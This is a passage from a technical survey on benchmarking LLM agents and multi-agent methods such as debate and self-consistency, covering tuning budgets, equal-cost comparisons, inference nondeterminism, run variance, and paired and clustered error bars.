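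Liu found that a formula with one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations, and concluded that practitioners can assess each component independently. That conclusion goes too far, because a formula based only on whether the agent had tools could explain most of the variation. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204, and those without averaged 0.043. A developer who has already decided to include tools needs to predict the much smaller differences among the combinations that have them.

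The results may not carry over to stronger models either. When Liu tested combinations of one to all five components on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5, most scored within 0.003 of each other.

A full factorial design tests every combination of components, so each added optional component doubles the number of combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with four optional components, which makes 16 combinations. A half-fraction design runs eight, chosen so that each component is present in four. These runs are enough to estimate each component's separate effect if interactions among three components are negligible, but they cannot separate an interaction between components A and B from one between C and D. If the results suggest such an interaction, the tester has to run more combinations.

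Whatever the ablation design, removing a component often removes model calls too. A three-agent debate without its second round makes three calls instead of six, so a lower score may reflect less computation rather than the loss of discussion. The remaining settings may also suit only the full system. Lourie and colleagues treat an ablation as a comparison between two methods, which implies that the reduced version should be tuned separately. Otherwise the ablation compares a tuned system with an untuned one, and the effect of tuning looks like the effect of the removed component.

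### What current tools automate

Several tools can generate and run combinations of settings. MALLM reads a debate's settings from a configuration file, runs batches of configurations, and produces charts with standard deviations across repeated runs. Because it keeps personas, discussion patterns and decision rules in separate modules, a tester can change one without rewriting the others. MALLM covers only debates on text-based tasks.

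*Peeking Under the Hood of Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACM's CAIS 2026 conference, describes a more general toolkit called MAESTRO. The toolkit packages 12 multi-agent systems from several frameworks, runs variants of them repeatedly, and records cost, time, failures and the order of the agents' calls. The conference summary presents it as a way to compare and tune systems, but the January 2026 paper *MAESTRO* says that users can adjust only a few parameters, such as the model and the use of tools. A sweep over debate rounds would have needed extra code at that point.

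UniACE's configuration has one part that describes the benchmark and how to run it, and another that describes the agents and how they are connected. According to Zhu and colleagues, this lets testers change the model, the benchmark or the arrangement of agents without editing the evaluation code.

*LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for comparing prompts. The tool lists every combination of the chosen prompts, models and data items, so two prompts, two models and 50 emails make 200 outputs. It estimates the cost before anything runs and can pause the job at a spending cap. It handles only single replies, so it could test the wording of a debater's opening prompt but not a whole debate.

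Generating combinations of settings is the easier part to automate. The tester still has to choose the ranges, keep the test tasks out of the search and decide how much tuning each method gets.

### A fair tuning budget

Huai and colleagues' protocol is a good starting point because it gives every competitor the same baseline, search space and number of trials. But competing agent methods cannot share a search space, because their hyperparameters differ. Self-consistency has no rounds to adjust, and AgentVerse has loops that debate lacks, so the tester can equalise only the resources used for searching.

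The number of configurations is the simplest measure, but configurations can use different amounts of compute. The 18 debate configurations need 14,400 calls for one pass over 100 tuning tasks. Self-consistency with five answers per task needs 500 calls per configuration, so the same number of calls would cover 28 configurations. Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by their average cost. For agent methods, tokens or money would be a better unit than calls, because later rounds of a debate have longer inputs.

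Spending the same amount on tuning each method gives cheap methods more trials and leaves complicated ones less thoroughly tuned. Anyone who adopts a method will also have to pay for tuning it, so needing 200 trials to beat a simple method is a real disadvantage, although developers of complicated methods could object that the comparison never shows what their methods can do. Plotting the expected best score against cost shows both the early disadvantage and any later lead. The extra trials also give cheap methods more chances of a lucky score, which is another reason to compare the winners on separate test tasks.

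Search ranges can favour one method even when every method gets the same tuning budget. If debate's developers supply a narrow range that they already know works, while self-consistency gets a wide one, debate starts with an advantage that the trial count doesn't reflect. The tester should set the ranges before the search, preferably with advice from each method's developers, and publish them. The trials should include each method's published configuration, so that the search cannot select one that performs worse on the tuning tasks.

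Development work done before a comparison is harder to equalise than work done during it. EvoMAC's developers worked with GPT-4o-mini, and its prompts kept the benefit of that work when the method was evaluated in MASLab. No harness can measure that effort afterwards. Testers can reduce the advantage by retuning every method on each model in the comparison and including at least one model that none of the developers used.

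A workable plan for comparing debate and self-consistency on 300 tasks would use 100 for tuning and 200 for testing. Each method gets a token budget equivalent to 14,400 calls for random search on the tuning tasks. The tester then fixes each method's best configuration and runs both on the test tasks with the same number of repeats. The report gives the test scores, both search ranges and every tuning result, including those from configurations that did badly, because readers need the full set to compute the expected-best curve.

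## Comparing methods at equal cost

Two methods with equal tuning budgets can still need very different amounts of compute to run. A debate with four agents and three rounds makes twelve model calls per problem, and papers often compare such methods with a single call. If the debate scores higher, the gain may come from the discussion or from having more attempts. Self-consistency with twelve sampled answers and a majority vote makes the same number of calls without any discussion, so it is a fairer baseline.

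Many published gains disappear when methods are compared at equal cost. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent methods. The multi-agent method beat a single answer generated without random sampling in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat a baseline that drew several samples.

One of the audited experiments, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Five agents debated on 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate was right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over the agents' answers before any discussion scored 74.7%. The discussion used extra calls and lowered accuracy by about three points. A harness that logs every reply can compute this vote from any debate without further model calls.

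A comparison can be useful even if the budgets don't match exactly. If a baseline does at least as well as a debate on an equal or smaller budget, the debate brought no gain over it. To credit the debate with a gain, the tester needs a baseline with at least as large a budget. For example, losing to a vote over five answers counts against a debate that uses twelve calls, but a win would prove little because the debate had the larger budget.

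### Calls, tokens, dollars and time

"Equal cost" can refer to several budgets:

- *Calls* are requests to the model, whatever their length.
- *Tokens* usually include everything the model reads and writes, though some studies count only its reasoning.
- *Dollars* are tokens multiplied by prices, which are normally higher for output than for input.
- *Time* runs from the question to the final answer, so calls made in parallel overlap.

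Suppose the problem in the twelve-call debate takes 200 tokens to state and every reply is 600 tokens long. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the other three agents' latest replies. The debate then writes 7,200 tokens, reads the problem twelve times (2,400 tokens) and reads 24 replies (14,400 tokens), for a total of 24,000. One independent sample uses 800 tokens, so the debate costs as many tokens as 30 samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the general formula for *K* agents and *T* rounds:

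samples = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes (0.75 in the example). If the agents reread all messages from earlier rounds, the figure rises from 30 samples to 48.

At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the debate costs 5.28 cents and a sample costs 0.32 cents, so the same money buys 16 samples. If every call takes ten seconds, the debate needs 30 seconds because each round waits for the one before. Thirty parallel samples need only ten. Now suppose that debate scores 72%, while self-consistency scores 70% with 12 samples, 71% with 16 and 73% with 30:

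| Budget | Samples allowed | Self-consistency | Debate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 12 | 70% | 72% | Debate |
| Dollars | 16 | 71% | 72% | Debate |
| Tokens | 30 | 73% | 72% | Self-consistency |
| Time | 30 or more in parallel | at least 73% | 72% | Self-consistency |

The scores are invented, but the differences in resource use follow from how debate works. Comparing methods at an equal number of calls favours debate because its later calls have longer inputs. For methods that run on the same model, tokens are usually the better basis for research comparisons, since prices change and waiting times depend on the provider. A company choosing a method may care more about dollars or time. Testers should record calls, tokens, dollars and time, and choose the main measure before seeing the scores.

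### How to read HAL's frontier

A comparison at one budget may not show how agents compare at others, so Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost for every benchmark in HAL. A line called the Pareto frontier joins the agents with the highest accuracy for their cost. For any agent below the line, another agent or a mixture of agents would be more accurate at the same cost.

Mixtures of agents count because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. Sending half the tasks to each would score about 28.5% at about three times o4-mini's cost. An agent that scored 28% at that cost would fall below the line, even though neither model alone is both cheaper and more accurate. The line starts at zero cost and zero accuracy because a user can also use no agent.

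On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model tested was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, probably because it cost $0.10 per million input tokens, while Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15. An agent can therefore be on the frontier because it is very cheap, even if it is fairly inaccurate. For readers who need a certain accuracy, only the part of the frontier above that accuracy is relevant.

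The frontier also depends on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier for one of eight benchmarks and on the token frontier for three, though tokens are not quite comparable across models. HAL has no time frontier because its large parallel runs hit rate limits that an ordinary user would not meet. Because the frontier is drawn through the best measured scores, an agent can reach it through a lucky run, just as a lucky run can win a sweep.

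The same kind of graph can compare methods on one model, with a separate curve for each method as its budget grows.

### What more agents and rounds bought in MASLab

Ye and colleagues drew such a graph for self-consistency, debate and AgentVerse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using Llama-3.3-70B. They varied the settings listed in the previous section, such as the number of debaters. More computation generally raised accuracy for all three methods. Self-consistency and AgentVerse gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens they used.

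AgentVerse improved most when it went from three loops to five. For debate, adding agents helped more than adding rounds, but this may be partly because it costs more. With *r* at 0.75, a debate with three agents and two rounds costs as much as 10.5 samples under the formula above. Doubling the rounds raises this to 25.5, while doubling the agents instead raises it to 34.5, because each agent reads all the others' replies.

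These curves cover only one model and one benchmark, and extra calls may not have helped much on that benchmark. In MASLab's main GPQA results for the same model, a single call prompted to reason step by step scored 53.0%, self-consistency 52.5%, and debate and AgentVerse 51.0% each. Over ten benchmarks, debate averaged 62.4% and self-consistency 61.6%, but these averages don't control for the number of tokens used.

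### Similar pass rates, very different costs

Costs can differ widely even between scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They drew the tasks at random within eight categories before running anything. All 300 rollouts had the same task instructions, a largely identical system prompt and a 15-minute limit. Each scaffold kept its own tools, retry rules and way of managing context. Goose and OpenHands stopped after 40 turns, but OpenCode had no setting to limit turns.

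Vats and Golev calculated tokens per solved task by dividing all the tokens a scaffold used, including those used on failures, by the number of tasks it solved.

| Model | Scaffold | Pass rate | Average turns | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose | 48% | 18 | 28,000 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenHands | 50% | 26 | 841,000 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenCode | 50% | 22 | 1,148,000 |
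| MiniMax M2.5 | Goose | 38% | 25 | 37,000 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | OpenHands | 46% | 24 | 843,000 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode | 46% | 27 | 1,547,000 |

The 40-fold gap in token use mentioned earlier was between OpenCode and Goose. They took similar numbers of turns, so a budget based on turns would have missed nearly all of the gap.

The factor of 40 may be too high. By my calculation from these results, Goose used about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, and OpenCode about 26,000. Goose's figure is surprisingly low for an agent that must repeatedly send its instructions and history to the model. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out text that the other scaffolds count. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because it compares totals, but that holds only if all the totals cover the same things. Every request went through OpenRouter, so its usage records could show whether they do.

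### Debate against independent samples

Most studies that match budgets find little or no benefit from debate. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (also known as *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods, using about six calls per question, on 36 combinations of four models and nine benchmarks. No debate method significantly beat a single step-by-step call in more than 20% of the combinations.

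Self-consistency did better still, scoring 82.1% on the knowledge test MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 74.7% for the original debate method. On MATH, the debate method scored slightly higher, at 75.4% to 74.0%. As token use increased, accuracy improved more reliably with self-consistency than with the debate methods.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues also looked at individual questions and found that debate often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis shows when this outweighs the corrections. If a round of debate corrects a share *a* of wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of right ones, an agent's accuracy *p* changes by

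(1 − p)a − pb

Debate lowers agents' average accuracy when their starting accuracy *p* is above a / (a + b), where *a* is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and *b* is the share of right answers that it spoils. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 80% then fall to 78%, while agents that start at 60% rise to 66%. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* do not depend on how many other agents are right, and it applies to single agents rather than their vote, but it may explain why the same debate can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

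Experiments with smaller models support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates with three agents and three rounds beat a single agent by 6.6 points on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Compared with a vote over nine samples, the debates had no lead on MMLU and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. They presumably also used more tokens than the nine samples, since the agents had to read each other's replies, which makes the result worse for debate.

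*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) isolates the effect of seeing other agents' answers by comparing debate with agents revising their own work alone. On a hard version of MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% when revising alone and 60.7% with debate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, where both methods used the same number of tokens, debate scored 1.5 points lower than self-consistency on MMLU-Pro.

Two studies are more favourable to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer attributes that are implied but not stated. A single call scored 85.7%. With ten calls each, majority voting scored 86.7% and debate 87.9%. With two agents and five rounds, the debate used as many tokens as 10 to 18 samples under the formula above, so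 giving the vote more samples might have closed the 1.2-point gap.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues suggest that debate would work better with a mixture of models. When agents switched randomly between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the original debate method averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama. The paper compares the mixed-model score with 72.5%, the average of the two models' scores with a single step-by-step call. But GPT-4o-mini scored 77.0% with one such call in the same paper, so the mixed-model debate did no better than a single call to the better model.

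### When agents divide the work

In a debate, all the agents work on the same question, whereas other multi-agent methods split a task into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. In one kind of team, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. In the others, the agents debated as peers, worked under a coordinator, or did both.

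| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |

The best result was a relative gain of 80.8% on financial analysis, and the worst was a loss of 70% on PlanCraft, which involves making objects in the game Minecraft. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. The coordinator assigned separate agents to find the recipe, check the inventory and make the object, although a single agent could do all this in three turns.

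Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents no longer help once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is at best a rough guide. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, a team of peers helped even though the single agent scored well above 45%. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent solved only 34.4% of the tasks, yet adding a coordinator lowered the score to 27.8%. The statistical effect behind the threshold was also no longer significant when the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

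It is also doubtful that the teams and the single agent had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and write that they matched tokens too, but elsewhere they put the teams' token budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. If the higher figures are right, the PlanCraft losses are stronger evidence against teams, because extra tokens did not prevent them, and the gain on the financial tasks was not made on an equal budget. Much of that gain also did not require communication, since the agents that worked separately scored about 55%.

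Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled reasoning tokens more directly. They set the same cap for a single agent and for five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. Their theoretical argument starts from everything the single agent can see, *C*, and the messages *M* that a team makes from it. The messages cannot contain more information about the correct answer *Y* than their source does:

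I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, so a team could still do better in practice.

With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8% across four models and two benchmarks. With 10,000 tokens, the gap narrowed, with averages of 42.6% and 42.0%. Debate scored clearly higher at 100 tokens, but that budget is too small for useful reasoning. It also did well with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, one of the two benchmarks, scoring 47.0% with 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for a single agent prompted to analyse the question at more length.

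The experiment gave each method the same cap on reasoning tokens, but the methods used different amounts. On FRAMES, the other benchmark, with a cap of 10,000, Qwen3 used an average of 1,307 reasoning tokens as a single agent and scored 26.3%. Debate used 4,061 and scored 24.0%.

### Budgets that one agent cannot use

Defenders of multi-agent methods can use that last result in their favour. A single agent that stops after 1,307 tokens leaves the other 8,693 unused, so a method that can turn them into accuracy is useful even if it is wasteful at small budgets. Kapoor and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. A team of agents can also read more material than fits in one context, or finish sooner by working in parallel.

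Self-consistency has limits too. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be wrong. Discussion might correct this error. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, which is why Zhang, Cui and colleagues left self-consistency out of their programming tests.

But a tester can use a large budget for independent attempts without relying on a vote. For open-ended answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which one final call chooses or combines several independent answers. Tran and Kiela tested a similar design, with a judge that picks the best answer. On FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge design's score rose from 43.0% to 71.9% as the cap went from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, while the single agent levelled off at about 70%. The extra tokens helped, though the final lead of 2.7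 points over the single agent was within the margin of error. Debate scored 69.7%, so these results don't suggest that discussion was the best use of the extra tokens.

Discussion has a better chance of helping when agents hold different information. If they all receive the same material, their messages cannot add information, and debate is only another way to use computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents with different information on a task called Hidden Profile, in which each agent saw part of the evidence. Debate beat a pool of separate agents that used less computation, but it did worse than a control with mismatched messages and worse than guessing among the four options. The agents evidently failed to use what the others knew.

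Teams may also help when a single agent loses track of its own reasoning. Tran and Kiela simulated this by replacing words in Qwen3's reasoning with random ones. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the words, but a team of agents working in sequence was clearly ahead at 70%. Such heavy damage is artificial, and it is not yet known whether long real tasks have the same effect.

Testing the reply properly means raising the budget until the best single-agent alternative stops improving, then checking whether the team can reach a higher score. Financial analysis looks like the most promising area for this test. It still lacks a comparison between the coordinated team and a set of independent single-agent runs, with a judge to choose among their reports and the same total number of tokens as the team.

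## Repeated runs, error bars and the reliability of rankings

Even with equal budgets, a gap between two methods means little if it is no larger than the gap between two runs of the same method. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same settings on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks, using the tool-calling scaffold at a temperature of 0. The first run scored 0.733 and the second scored 0.867.

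Thirteen of the 15 tasks had the same outcome in both runs, and the other two went from failure to success. Two chance flips will go in the same direction half the time, so the rise is no evidence of improvement. The same model's scores across τ-bench's four scaffolds ranged from 0.533 to 0.733, a difference of three tasks. A simple rerun moved the score almost as much, so the paper treats its comparison of scaffolds as a rough estimate.

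### Why identical settings give different results

Most agents run at a temperature above 0, so the model picks each token partly at random. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but it often doesn't, even when the provider hasn't changed anything at the endpoint.

The company Thinking Machines traced the main cause of nondeterminism in LLM inference in September 2025. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects how the sum is rounded. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a user's summary of the work on OpenAI's forum, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The errors inside a model are far smaller,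 but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Servers without graphics processors have the same problem, according to a passage from the original post quoted by Willison (2025).

In *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the blogger msuiche describes an experiment by Thinking Machines. The company sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different replies, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. It then replaced some of the server's routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies matched.

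This fix slows the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the serving program SGLang, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines post. SGLang also accepts a random seed with each request, which makes runs repeatable at higher temperatures too.

Repeatable runs help testers find bugs and check a port against the original code, but they don't make a score more precise. A method that scores 62% every time with one seed might score 59% every time with another, and a tester who ran only the first seed wouldn't see the difference.

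Small differences also grow over a long rollout. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two temperatures for each model and repeating every configuration ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs at a temperature of 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

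Repeated runs still diverge at a temperature of 0, but later. For DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, a typical pair of runs first differed at token 5 with a temperature of 1.0 and at token 56 with a temperature of 0. In a debate between agents, a different first answer also enters the other agents' histories, although the final vote may cancel its effect.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, found the most variation between runs on complex tasks that involve several applications. Each decision in a task is another point where two runs can diverge. On an expense-reimbursement task, Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, and would have looked equal in a table of best scores, but Qwen did not reach that score consistently over three runs.

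### How much scores vary

These are four of the 12 configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. They wrote the minimal scaffold themselves, and DeepSWE was trained in the R2E-Gym scaffold.

| Model | Scaffold | Temperature | Average of ten runs | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Minimal | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8%, 32.4% |
| DeepSWE | Minimal | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2%, 21.4% |
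| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4%, 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8%, 25.2% |

Across all 12, the lowest and highest runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would therefore differ by more than two points about a third of the time, so a two-point gain based on one run of each method is weak evidence of an improvement.

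Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation, and it lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points in the minimal scaffold. Changing the temperature changes the system under test, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing it to make scores steadier.

Averaging several runs works better. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two agents, the number of runs each agent needs is about

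n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Nine runs of each of two methods on 500 tasks make 9,000 rollouts, which would cost about $16,600 at HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout.

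Repeated runs also reveal how consistent an agent is. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent solved a task in *c* of *m* attempts, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) counts combinations, as before. A task solved in six of ten attempts has a pass@2 of 87% and a pass^2 of 33%. For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, the average over all tasks was 34.4% for one attempt, 52.9% for pass@5 and 15.5% for pass^5. A user who can check the results and try again will care about the second figure, and one who needs the agent to work every time will care about the third.

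Models with similar averages can differ widely in their worst runs. *The Double Measurement Confound* tested models on extracting trade records from an unreliable data source, with 50 runs per model. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's lowest score was 0, while Haiku's was 0.787.

### The error bar on a difference

Suppose debate solves 124 of 200 tasks (62%) and self-consistency solves 116 (58%), with one attempt per task. The standard error measures how much the four-point difference would typically vary if the testers repeated the experiment with other tasks of the same kind. If each method had run on its own separate set of 200 tasks, it would be

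√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 4.9 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from −5.6 to 13.6 points.

But both methods ran on the same tasks, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same ones:

| | Self-consistency solves it | Self-consistency fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate solves it** | 106 | 18 |
| **Debate fails** | 10 | 66 |

Only the 28 tasks on which the methods disagree contribute to the difference. A paired analysis scores each task +1 if only debate solved it, −1 if only self-consistency did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is 0.04, the same four points as before, and its standard error is

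√[(28/200 − 0.04²) / 200] = 2.6 points

Pairing nearly halves the standard error without any extra rollouts, because each task's difficulty affects both methods and largely cancels out when their scores are subtracted. The interval now runs from −1.2 to 9.2 points, which still includes zero, so the result is compatible with no difference between the methods. Under a sign test, the probability that a fair coin would split 28 tosses at least as unevenly as 18 to 10 is 18%.

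The interval also contains a nine-point advantage for debate, which many users would consider large, so the result does not show that the methods are equally good. To show that two methods are practically equivalent, a tester has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would be unimportant, perhaps two points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits and also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A harness could do the same by entering debate twice under different names and checking that the analysis finds no difference.

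If the methods kept disagreeing at the same rate, the interval would just exclude zero at about 330 tasks. A new experiment would need about 680 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference, and many agent benchmarks have far fewer.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N) for accuracy *p* on *N* tasks. This rule of thumb gives 3.5 points in the example. The invented results give a lower figure, 2.6 points, because the two methods disagree on only 14% of tasks, while the rule implies about 24%. Two methods that run on the same model may well agree more often than two different models do. Readers can use the rule to judge a published gap when a paper gives no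 error bar, but testers with per-task results should calculate the paired error directly.

### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

The standard error in this example covers two kinds of chance. One is prediction noise, which makes a model succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. The other is data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Wang separates them with the law of total variance:

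total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The spread between repeated runs on the same tasks measures only prediction noise. In Wang's illustration, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. One answers a random 50 correctly and the other a random 52, and both give the same answers on every run. Repeated runs would show no variation, but each score has a standard error of five points, so the two-point lead could easily reverse on another 100 questions.

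Published error bars sometimes leave out data noise, the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises the 2026 paper on Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals only on the spread between runs. The same caution applies to Bjarnason and colleagues' run counts. DeepSWE averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error of a single run on 500 tasks, including both sources of noise, is √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points, so the choice of tasks adds about as much variance as the randomness between runs. Nine runs can establish a two-point difference on these 500 tasks, but may not be enough to show that it would hold on similar tasks.

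Data noise does not matter if the tester cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, for example because they are important open problems. Most papers are meant to show that a method is better in general, so they need to account for both kinds of noise.

Lowering the temperature can change the balance between prediction noise and data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code does, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A low temperature can therefore make runs look more consistent without making the comparison more reliable.

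After the tester pairs the results, prediction noise usually makes up most of the remaining noise, so averaging over repeated attempts can help a great deal. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired analysis of single attempts can detect a difference between two models near 50% accuracy only if it is at least 11 percentage points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

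A harness can estimate prediction noise much better if it keeps every result instead of only the total for each run. Wang simulated five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. The usual estimate is the variance of the five run scores. Calculating the variance within each task and combining the results gave an estimate with about 500 times less variance. The advantage is smaller for tasks that almost always succeed or fail, but keeping the individual results requires no extra runs.

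### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

Suppose a method attempts each of the 200 tasks five times and succeeds in 60% of the 1,000 rollouts. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. This is too small because attempts at the same task form a cluster and tend to have the same outcome. If all five attempts at each task had the same outcome, the extra 800 rollouts would add no information and the correct standard error would be 3.5 points, the same as for one attempt per task.

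Real benchmarks fall in between. With *K* attempts at each of *N* tasks, the standard error is

√[(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N]

If half the variance comes from the tasks and half from the runs, the standard error in the example is √[(0.12 + 0.12/5) / 200], or 2.7 points. Testers can calculate it without knowing this split in advance by averaging the attempts at each task and finding the standard error of the 200 averages. To compare two methods, they do the same with the difference between the methods' averages on each task.

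*evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, warns that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. With K attempts per task, the ratio cannot exceed √K, so a factor above three requires at least ten attempts. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), which found that typical pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

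Clusters can also contain different tasks. Rewordings of one question are not independent, and neither are bugs in one code repository if an agent that understands the repository can fix them all. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles rewordings with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing results and recalculates the score each time. The bootstrap draws whole questions, with all their rewordings, instead of individual answers. The same approach works for rollouts if the tester keeps all attempts at a task together.

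Five attempts per task could settle the comparison of debate and self-consistency. Wang found that prediction noise made up roughly four-fifths of the variance in paired differences between models on the 500-problem version of MATH. If the same share applied here and the lead stayed at four points, the standard error would fall from 2.6 to 1.6 points and the interval would run from 0.9 to 7.1. More attempts could never reduce the standard error below 1.2 points, because the data noise would remain.

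For the same number of rollouts, adding new tasks reduces noise more than repeating attempts at the same tasks. Running 1,000 tasks once each averages out both kinds of noise, while running 200 tasks five times each averages out less of the data noise. Repeated attempts make sense when a benchmark has no more tasks, or when the goal is to measure consistency.

Comparing many methods also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. Ten equally good methods make 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. The *evalci* library can correct for this, but not for configurations that researchers tried and didn't report, which is the selection problem described under sweeps.

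### What a ranking has to hold across

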